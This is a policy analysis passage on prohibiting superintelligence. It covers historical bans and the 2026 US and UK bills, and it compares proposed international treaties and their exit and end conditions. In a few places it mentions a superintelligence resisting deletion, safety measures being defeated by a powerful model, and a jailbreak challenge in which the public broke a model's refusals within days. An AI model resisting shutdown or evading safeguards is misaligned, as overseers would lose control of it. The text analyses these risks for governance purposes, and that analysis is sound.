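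Inspectors cannot destroy chemical weapons that a state does not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. In April 2017 it used sarin again, in the town of Khan Shaykhun. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible, and Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. After the government fell in 2024, inspectors suspected that the country had more than 100 chemical weapons sites, though the old government had declared only 27.

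Russia was also a member in 2018 when, according to the British government, its operatives used a nerve agent in an attempted assassination in Salisbury. The convention lets any member request a challenge inspection, at short notice, of a site in another member state. No member has ever done so, even after these attacks, because members consider it too provocative, so the right adds little to verification.

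Violations on this scale did not undo the convention's main achievement, the destruction of the Russian and American arsenals. A few hundred kilograms of hidden sarin can kill many people but cannot replace those arsenals. The convention can therefore tolerate some cheating, but a ban on superintelligence could not.

### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful ban was on a commercial product, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, but its members soon tightened this to a complete phase-out. Every country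 has since joined, and they have eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances the protocol controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

Two rules made joining the Montreal Protocol attractive. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to join would lose access to most of the market. Rich members also paid poorer ones to switch away from CFCs, through a fund that has distributed several billion dollars. Once enough large economies had joined, staying out made little sense, even for a government that did not care about the ozone layer. The suppliers of AI chips could put similar pressure on a country that refused to join a ban.

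The protocol also had advantages that a ban on superintelligence would lack. DuPont, the largest manufacturer of CFCs, earned only about 2% of its revenue from them and expected to sell the substitutes as well. The leading AI companies have staked almost everything on building more capable models. Consumers could buy a refrigerator that worked without CFCs and hardly notice the change. Existing AI and specialised tools can replace some of what superintelligence might offer, but not the military dominance or the scientific breakthroughs that its supporters hope for.

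Violations of the Montreal Protocol leave traces in the air. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned substance, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. They traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal factories, and emissions soon fell sharply. Air monitoring had detected the violation without factory inspections, but it took about six years. The ozone layer could recover from such a delay, but a secret superintelligence project would probably have finished long before then.

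### Cloning and gene-edited babies

Scottish scientists showed in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many governments quickly banned using the technique to produce a child. There is no binding worldwide treaty. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, but it has no legal force. Even so, there is no credible evidence that a cloned human has been born.

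Few people had much to gain by breaking the bans on human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from 277 attempts, and a similar rate of failure in humans would have meant miscarriages and sick children. Infertile couples already had other ways to have a baby. Most people also found the idea repugnant, so a doctor who succeeded might have gone to prison instead of being honored. The cloning bans support the view that restraint can last without inspectors, but only when almost nobody wants the product.

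Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways its descendants can inherit, might one day prevent serious genetic diseases. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines forbade this and leading scientists had called it irresponsible, but he had gone ahead with a small team and a forged ethics certificate. A third edited child was born later. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

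The response to He Jiankui was an effective deterrent, as nobody else is known to have produced an edited baby since. But the rules had not stopped him, and most of the world learned of the experiment only after the twins were born. He needed little more than a laboratory, a fertility clinic and willing parents. A project to build superintelligence currently needs a vast data centre, so it would be much harder to hide. If better algorithms made such a project affordable for a small team, the two cases would be much more alike.

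The ban on embryo editing may also weaken as the technique improves. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe. A technology that nobody wants at first can attract customers and investors later, and AI already has both.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. Scientists generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety rules for riskier experiments, but that the most dangerous experiments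 should wait. The American government issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

The Asilomar case is useful because most agreements contain no plan for lifting restrictions that have served their purpose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found no criteria for doing so in any of the treaties he surveyed, which include the NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Their provisions for ending restrictions mainly cover a member that wants to leave early. The researchers at Asilomar, however, worked out what would make each kind of experiment acceptable. For example, they could weaken a bacterium so that it died outside the laboratory, then test whether it did.

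No comparable test exists for superintelligence. If Scher and colleagues are right, a developer would not know whether its safety measures worked until the system was powerful enough to defeat them. The scientists in 1974 were also a small community, mostly paid by governments, with few products to sell. Even so, in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to isolate the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the authorities had not yet approved for the purpose. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work legally. AI developers face far more intense competition than these scientists did, and would have to hold back for much longer than seven months.

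### Technologies that nobody built

Famous treaties are a biased sample of attempts at restraint. Diplomats spend years on a treaty only if a technology is important enough to worry about, and they usually succeed only if the parties can bear to give it up. Scher and colleagues cite the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for prohibiting a new technology. Governments did act before any army had used these weapons widely, which is rare, but armies had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier. A ban on a weapon that armies could do without is weak evidence that states would give up one they badly wanted.

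There is also a bias in the other direction. Maas argues that people remember dangerous weapons and broken treaties but largely forget projects that never went ahead. His examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and a ten-gigaton bomb, with about 670,000 times the yield of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas commented that his wider survey had about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis.

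Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that if people fear a machine that could destroy humanity, not building it is an obvious option that deserves at least some consideration. Her organisation, AI Impacts, looks for past "resisted technological temptations", which its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines as cases in which an actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor.

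AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the project has investigated:

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering to cool the climate | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
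| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during COVID-19 | Ethics boards risk blame for harm to volunteers but not for delays |

These very large figures refute the claim that people always pursue a valuable technology. But most of the value would have gone to the general public. A country that cooled the climate would have shared the benefit with the whole world, and an ethics board that approved a risky trial would have gained almost nothing. A company or state that built superintelligence would expect to keep much of the benefit for itself, but it would also share in the disaster if it lost control. None of the decision-makers in the table faced a comparable personal danger, so restraint could be easier with superintelligence if its developers believed in the risk.

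Many of the dropped projects also involved no real restraint. Maas concedes that some looked unworkable or too expensive, or duplicated a technology that already existed. One of his more doubtful examples is the early electric car. He attributes its decline to the more masculine image of petrol engines, but limited battery range is at least as plausible an explanation. Such lists show that restraint is possible, but nobody can use them to calculate how likely it is, because the researchers searched for cases of restraint and did not count all the tempting technologies that people went on to build.

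Maas doubts that AI resembles the most promising cases. States found it easier to abandon a technology that required years of work before it produced results, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution. AI companies already earn billions from each generation of models, and several of them are competing to build the next.

### Where the likeness to superintelligence breaks down

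Software is much easier to copy than a bomb or a chemical plant. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which still needed about a decade to make a bomb because it had to build the machines and enrich the uranium. Someone who stole the weights of a superintelligent model could run it immediately, given enough chips. Hatz notes that releasing weights has no direct nuclear equivalent and could undermine controls on hardware. A ban would have to prevent anyone from training the model, since controls on copying it might fail within hours.

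The line between legal and illegal work is also less certain for AI. A laboratory can test whether a sample contains CFC-11 or sarin, and an embryo has either been implanted or not. Inspectors have no reliable test for how far a new training method would take a model towards superintelligence. They can measure compute, but a compute threshold, unlike a ban on a particular chemical, becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers then need less compute to reach the same capability.

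People also agree less about the harm superintelligence might cause. Everyone accepted that nuclear weapons destroy cities, and by the late 1980s the evidence on ozone was strong enough to persuade even DuPont. Experts' estimates of the chance of disaster from superintelligence range from negligible to close to certain.

The greatest difference is that a single violation of a ban on superintelligence could be final. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online to accompany a book by MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares, compares the danger of one superintelligence built outside a treaty to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. Four of the world's roughly 195 states, about 2%, have nuclear weapons outside the NPT, and most observers still consider the treaty a success. Suppose ten actors could build a superintelligence, and each had an independent 2% chance of doing so despite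 a ban. The chance that at least one would succeed is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). To keep the overall chance below 5%, each actor's chance would have to be about 0.5% or less. The true risk could be higher, because most of the 195 states never tried to build a bomb, while the ten actors would be those with the most to gain.

A ban on superintelligence would have one advantage that the nuclear and biological treaties lacked at the start. The most important input, leading AI chips, comes from a handful of companies in a few allied countries, and no state can yet make these chips entirely on its own. The table compares the earlier cases with such a ban.

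| Technology | Value given up | Visibility of violations | Control of inputs | Substitutes | Verification | Agreement about harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy (Baruch Plan) | Very high | Medium | Uranium, in several countries | None | Proposed | High | Never adopted |
| Nuclear weapons (NPT) | High | Medium | Strong | Allies' protection | Inspections, with gaps | High | Nine nuclear states; several members cheated |
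| Biological weapons | Low for nuclear powers | Low | Weak | Nuclear weapons | None | High | Huge Soviet violation |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Medium | Moderate | Other weapons | Inspections | High | Declared stocks destroyed; some later use |
| CFCs | Low | High, but slow to detect | Strong | Good | Reporting and air monitoring | High | About 99% phased out |
| Human cloning | Very low | Low | Weak | Other fertility treatment | None | High | No confirmed births |
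| Heritable genome editing | Low, but rising | Low | Weak | Embryo screening | Very little | Fairly high | Three known births |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Moderate, for a short time | Low | Weak | Other experiments | Peer pressure | Uncertain | Pause kept, then lifted |
| Superintelligence (proposed) | Potentially enormous | High for large sites, low for their use | Strong for new chips | Partial | Untested | Low | None yet |

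## Bans in national law

A state can ban superintelligence on its own territory without waiting for a treaty. It already has police and courts there, and it can search a company's offices, imprison its managers or cut off its electricity. In September 2026 legislators in Washington and London each introduced a bill that would use such powers against AI developers, but neither bill has become law.

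### The American bill

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, three weeks after announcing it. The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. According to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026), a separate pause on "advanced" AI would start immediately and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Grok 4 took about fifty times that threshold, so the pause would stop the leading developers from training their next models, though a new model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would still be legal.

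The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take years if the Senate refused to confirm a secretary, or much less time if a president who disliked the pause hired quickly and approved lenient rules. A long pause would also become less effective as algorithms improved. If they became ten times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, then after two years a legal training run just below the threshold would match a run of almost 10²⁷ FLOP today, about twice the compute used to train Grok 4.

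After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to develop or sell advanced AI, Stan reports. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call. The bill would thus replace the pause with a licensing system for everything short of superintelligence. The department, advised by a board of independent experts, would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

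It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Officials can dismantle a data centre, but a model's weights are files, and it is hard to prove that every copy has been deleted. A system that could overthrow the government might also prevent officials from deleting it. The power would be most useful against a model that was close to superintelligence or still in training.

Individuals who tried to break or evade the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which the trade publication MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter. Most large American companies get their charters from a state, usually Delaware, so federal prosecutors would probably need a court to order the dissolution. The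 company's chips, model weights and researchers would remain, so the law would also have to stop a buyer from continuing its work. Executives may find the threat of prison more credible, since a government could hesitate to dissolve a company whose software its own agencies use.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). But the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants an enforceable deal with China, did not endorse the bill and preferred "a more measured approach". On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other representatives introduced a much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act,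 which would have a federal standards institute publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents, Common Dreams reported.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel introduced his bill in the House of Commons on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. ControlAI's draft sets harsher penalties for individuals than the American bill, up to life in prison. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus a daily fine if the offence continued. For a company with £100 billion in turnover, the maximum would be £10 billion plus about £14 million a day. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research.

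After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate the weights, data, code and hardware involved, including every backup, and order them destroyed unless investigators still needed them. The ban would also bind the Crown, so ministers could not legally run their own superintelligence project.

The Home Secretary would enforce the law, partly through the companies that supply computing power. Designated suppliers would keep a register of their customers, how much compute each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. Every supplier would have to report a suspected offence, much as banks report suspected money laundering. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions, such as filtering material that teaches hacking out of their training data. (The published draft attaches the penalty for ignoring these precautions to the wrong subsection, which a parliamentary committee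 would need to correct.)

Inspectors could enter business premises, test a model and forbid the developer to watch, so that the developer could not train later models to pass the tests. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no law. The draft would also reduce liability for people who report others' offences and create a scheme to encourage developers to report their own accidents. Without such a scheme, life sentences would give a laboratory a strong reason to hide an unexpected jump in a model's abilities.

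The draft bill would apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. It would cover a model that Google DeepMind designed in London and trained in an American data centre, but Google could avoid the ban by moving the whole project abroad. To address this, the bill would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban, convene ministers from different countries at least twice a year, and prepare plans for a superintelligence built elsewhere.

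On 11 September more than 70 members of both houses asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, but Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security.

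A private member's bill rarely becomes law without the government's help, because Parliament gives such bills very little time. The Commons had set the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists bills on housing, cancer, coastal health services and gambling first that day. Bills lower on a Friday list usually come up at the end without debate, and a shout of "Object" is enough to postpone them. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025) records this happening to three bills in a row.

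The superintelligence bill evidently got no debate that day. Six days later the Welsh nationalist MP Ben Lake opened a debate that Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". The government has shown more interest in brokering an international agreement than in passing a ban at home. Burnham has called Britain "uniquely positioned" to broker one, though ministers were still struggling to agree how far their own rules should go, according to Breese (2026) in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

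### What governments can already do

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could take a leading model off the market without a new law. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the president's executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

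Export controls suit this purpose because they cover technology as well as goods. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company releases controlled technology to foreigners, including those living in the United States. A developer with customers and staff from many countries may find it easier to withdraw a model than to separate them by nationality.

Anthropic complied, which suggests that a large state can quickly stop a company on its territory. But the order covered models that customers were already using, and withdrawing a product leaves the weights, the chips and the research team in place. A ban on superintelligence has to stop training, because a model might be dangerous even before its release. The order would also have achieved little against a model whose weights anyone could download.

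Executive measures do not necessarily last. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A statute is harder to undo, and it can authorise prison sentences and inspections that a president could not introduce by executive order.

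Some campaigners hope a court will act first. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

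California judges can order a company to stop an unfair practice. But the plaintiffs will find it harder to show that they may sue, because the state's unfair competition law generally requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, while extinction is a future harm that would fall on everyone. A victory would bind only the five companies they sued. The case could still force executives to explain under oath why they are building something they have called a threat to humanity.

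### The lead a lone ban gives away

The main objection to a national ban is that other countries would continue developing superintelligent AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would keep it that way. If MIRI is right that the nearest Chinese company is about six months behind, a halt by the United States alone would cause only a short delay.

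The delay could be longer than six months, because a Chinese company that caught up with today's American models would still have to build superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is three years away at the American companies' present pace and a Chinese company is six months behind. If the Chinese company keeps up that pace after the American companies stop, it gets there in three and a half years, a delay of only six months. But it may be slower on its own, because Chinese companies have fewer chips, and followers learn from a leader's published results and train on its models' outputs. At half the pace, it would take seven years, a delay of four years.

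A national ban could also speed up development in countries without one. Researchers whose work had become illegal in California might take jobs in those countries, and their former employers might build data centres there. American law could forbid both to some extent, but the British draft exempts work done wholly overseas.

Supporters of acting first reply that a large state can influence what others do. The American bill would make it national policy to pursue treaties, coordination with allies and export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt new data centres at home and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Combining the two measures makes sense, because a government that stopped its own companies but let chipmakers sell to foreign rivals would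 speed up the projects it feared.

Past unilateral bans have had mixed results. The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and American manufacturers later supported international limits partly because they wanted foreign competitors to face similar rules. A domestic ban on superintelligence could lead AI companies to lobby for a treaty for the same reason. But when the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union still expanded its own programme.

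A unilateral ban also affects treaty negotiations. A rival that fears an American superintelligence has less reason to sign once Congress has ruled it out. The United States could threaten to resume development, since it would still have its chips, weights and researchers. That threat is more believable under a temporary pause than a permanent ban, but a permanent ban does more to convince a rival that the race is over. Congress could try to keep the threat believable and still reassure China by passing a ban that takes effect only when China adopts an equivalent one, but the law would delay nothing until then.

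Britain has much less to bargain with. It makes few of the chips and hosts a small share of the data centres, so a British ban would mainly restrict Google DeepMind. The ban would be valuable because it would show that a government with a leading laboratory was willing to accept the resulting losses.

### Public opinion and the new Congress

Polls suggest that the idea of a ban is popular. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% said superintelligence should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, 60% favoured outlawing "smarter-than-human" AI, according to Time. Campaigners for a ban commissioned both polls. People who support a ban in general might not support one that China had not joined, or one that cost them money.

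Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but AI seems to have swayed few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026). Candidates backed by the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and those backed by pro-safety groups did well, so Transformer considers strong AI legislation much more likely than before.

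The Sanders and Casar bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so they will have to reintroduce it. It was unlikely to pass under the Republicans, but a Democratic majority may at least give it a hearing. Trump could still veto it, and overriding him would take two thirds of each house. He repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI in his September speech at the United Nations. Casar's narrower proposal on recursive self-improvement may attract more support from reluctant members. Progressives are also pressing Democratic presidential candidates to adopt the full ban, according to *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026). Unless Trump changes his mind or many Republicans turn against him, the earliest the full ban could become law is January 2029.

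## An international agreement not to build superintelligence

A national ban leaves foreign developers free to carry on. An international agreement would solve this problem only if it held back every state able to build superintelligence, so its membership and exit rules matter as much as the ban itself. The most detailed draft is from Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who published it in November 2025. They think it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they acknowledge in a July 2026 conference version that the political will does not exist.

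### Who would run MIRI's agreement

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. Most frontier development takes place in these countries, so no halt can work without them. Scher and colleagues also want as few parties as possible to have a say in changing the rules, so that the rules can keep up with the technology. The council could later admit other states that are powerful or have particular leverage over AI. Taiwan has more leverage than almost anyone because it makes most of the advanced chips, but China is very unlikely to accept it as a member state.

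A technical body would do the daily work. It would approve and monitor medium-sized training runs, coordinate inspections and decide which research to restrict.

A council of two has no tie-breaking vote, so if the United States suspected a secret Chinese project, China could block any finding against itself. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this problem by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering, so that neither has to rely on the council for proof. This does not settle what happens when one country is convinced and the other denies everything. In 1946, Baruch tried to solve the same problem by proposing to remove the great powers' veto over penalties, and the Soviet Union objected strongly.

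Each member would have to:

- stop illegal training runs and restricted research on its territory
- locate its AI chips and move all but the smallest clusters into monitored facilities
- give inspectors access to those facilities
- keep chips and chipmaking equipment away from states outside the agreement

A treaty binds governments, so each member would also need domestic laws that bind its companies. In the United States, a treaty requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate. A president could sign an executive agreement without that vote, but a successor could also withdraw from it without one, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

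Many of the drawbacks that Scher and colleagues admit, such as leaked secrets and damage to industry, would affect the United States most, and it would also give up its lead. China would lose the chance to overtake it and would have to let American inspectors into its data centres. Scher and colleagues also concede that the agreement might fail. Leaders might one day have to choose between the risk of staying in the agreement while someone secretly builds superintelligence and the risk of leaving to build it themselves.

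### Bringing in other states

An agreement between the United States and China alone would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest developer would probably catch up with the frontier within a couple of years. They propose offering other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and they expect nearly all to join once the two leading powers have joined. States that refused would be unable to buy advanced chips and could face economic sanctions.

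Access to chips is a strong incentive to join because almost no country can make them. But the agreement would also favor the countries that already have advanced models. Existing models would stay legal, so American and Chinese companies could keep selling theirs, while a French or Indian company could not train a model to match them. India has refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than fifty years because it considers a similar division between nuclear and non-nuclear states discriminatory. To win over such countries, the United States and China might have to guarantee them access to the existing models on good terms.

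### Leaving the agreement

If a treaty contains no rule on withdrawal, a member generally has no right to leave. Finke, who surveyed how treaties end, quotes the exceptions in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties: a state may leave if every party consents, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or if circumstances have changed fundamentally in a way that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a likely example of such a change is a country outside the agreement getting a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

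Most arms treaties let a member leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The draft treaty that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book also allows this, with twelve months' notice. Unusually, it would require the departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters during that year, and the remaining members could still act against it afterwards. A state that left to build superintelligence would be very unlikely to give up its chips first, so the clause would mainly give the other members a year's warning and a legal basis for responding.

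### From transparency to a full halt

Scher and colleagues propose building up to a full halt in stages, because governments are unwilling to accept one now. Transparency and confidence-building measures would come first, and more demanding obligations would follow as political support grew. For example, governments could first warn each other of accidents, then declare their large data centres, then admit foreign inspectors and finally stop large training runs. Arms control has often developed this way, and the early steps would be useful even if the later ones never came.

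The drawback is that this takes time. Scher and colleagues warn that delay lets chips spread and gives states more reason to build secret facilities. They think such facilities probably do not exist yet on a large scale. Algorithms would also continue to improve, making the planned compute limits less effective. Governments could save some time by building the means of inspection before agreeing on what to forbid.

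### Three other designs

The treaty Miotti proposed in 2023 gives no country a special role. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute limits, and would negotiate to create an agency to enforce them. They would also have to rehearse emergency measures, such as stopping a training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model. The agency would do its own research on powerful AI and could lift the ban once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build superintelligence safely. It would be judging its own work, and its staff might want to proceed.

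In 2024, Miotti and three co-authors wrote a longer plan for ControlAI called *A Narrow Path*. Its first phase would use national laws to try to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. The second would create international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undoing those laws. Scientists would wait until the third phase to work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control.

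Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed two caps in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. One would limit training to 10²⁷ FLOP (about twice the compute used for Grok 4), and the other would limit the running of a model to 10²⁰ operations a second (the maximum output of about 100,000 H100s). The training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, but the second cap would restrict a developer who used a vast data centre to run an old model as an automated researcher, which MIRI's limits do not cover.

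| Design | Who decides | What is forbidden | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | The United States and China | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Until it is safe, possibly decades |
| Miotti's treaty | All members, then a new agency | Human-level AI and any model above 10²⁴ FLOP | Until the agency has evidence of safety |
| *A Narrow Path* | National governments, then international bodies | Superintelligence and the abilities that lead to it | 20 years |
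| *Keep the Future Human* | National governments, then agreements between them | AI above the caps on training and running | Indefinitely |

The designs also make different assumptions about China. MIRI's agreement cannot start without China. Miotti's treats China as an ordinary member, although a treaty that China did not sign would achieve little. *A Narrow Path* requires China to pass strict laws before there is a treaty to reassure it about the United States. Aguirre argues that neither China nor the United States would gain from a race because neither could control the result, so each has its own reason to stop. His argument holds only if both governments consider the danger high, as in the third row of the payoff table for two rivals.

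Miotti's treaty has no article on states that do not join. Its members would report suspected dangerous projects to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia could each veto a response. Aguirre (2026) relies on trade instead, asking every country in *Statement* in September 2026 to exclude AI companies from its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements. A group of rich countries could do this without waiting for the superpowers, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade to put pressure on countries that refused to join. Exclusion would work against a company that needs foreign customers, but not against a military project.

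Aguirre's statement is also an example of campaigners adapting their demands to what governments might accept. He asks for licences before development and release, criminal liability for executives and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, particularly recursive self-improvement, but does not repeat his institute's call for a complete ban on superintelligence.

### How a ban would end

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their proposed ban. Researchers would need years of success in solving alignment problems and an established consensus that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project would have to build the system. Leaders might also want solutions to unemployment and concentrated power. These conditions are sensible but vague, and somebody would have to decide when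 the world had met them.

Finke judges conditions for ending or relaxing an agreement by four standards. The most important is accuracy, or whether a condition is met only when the danger has fallen. The others are how easily everyone can verify the condition, how much freedom it leaves to states, and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully. He assumes the agreement caps training compute and members raise the cap in steps.

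| Way to end or relax the ban | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom for states | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A joint global project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
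| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

A ban with a fixed term is simple, but its end date doesn't depend on whether superintelligence would be safe, and developers can prepare to race as soon as the ban expires. If lifting the ban depends on whether incidents occur, someone who wants to prolong it could cause an accident. If lifting it depends on a joint project, any country the project needs can keep the ban in force by refusing to take part.

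Safety criteria come closest to the purpose of the ban, but they are hard to write. Finke describes a test in which people spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten harmful requests. Nobody got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that accepted the first test as proof of safety would have lifted the ban even though the model's protections could still be broken.

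Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The ban would last five years, and in that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree by then, they could extend the ban by two years or end it. Any member could leave with four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so members could respond before an outsider with newly acquired chips overtook them.

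### If scientists disagree

Suppose that after five years the organisation asks 100 experts how likely a catastrophe would be if the ban ended. Seventy put the chance at 1%, and thirty put it at 20%. The organisation proposes to relax the ban if the median estimate is below 2%. The median is 1%, so the ban would be relaxed at once. But the mean is 6.7%, and one of the two leading countries insists on using it because it gives weight to the worried minority. The other accepts the median and wants to relax the ban.

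Under Finke's recommendation, the members have now failed to agree on the conditions. They can extend the ban, but the country that wants to go ahead has no reason to consent. Finke does not say what happens if they cannot agree on an extension either. The ban has a fixed term, so the disagreement would presumably let it lapse, even though thirty experts had warned of a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

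The other designs lead to different results. MIRI's ban would continue, because a 70 to 30 split is hardly an established consensus. Miotti's agency could side with the majority and lift the ban. Under *A Narrow Path*, the national bans would have 15 years left to run.

Finke's plan would be safer if the ban stayed in force until the members agreed to relax it. But a country that was behind could then refuse consent indefinitely to hold back the leader, and a leader that foresaw this might never sign, or could use the four-month exit. A better compromise might be to raise the compute limit slightly and see which group of experts predicted the results more accurately. That would help if the two groups expected different results from moderately stronger models. If the thirty worried experts thought the danger would appear only in a system too powerful to correct, no safe experiment could show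 which group was right.

### The United Nations in September 2026

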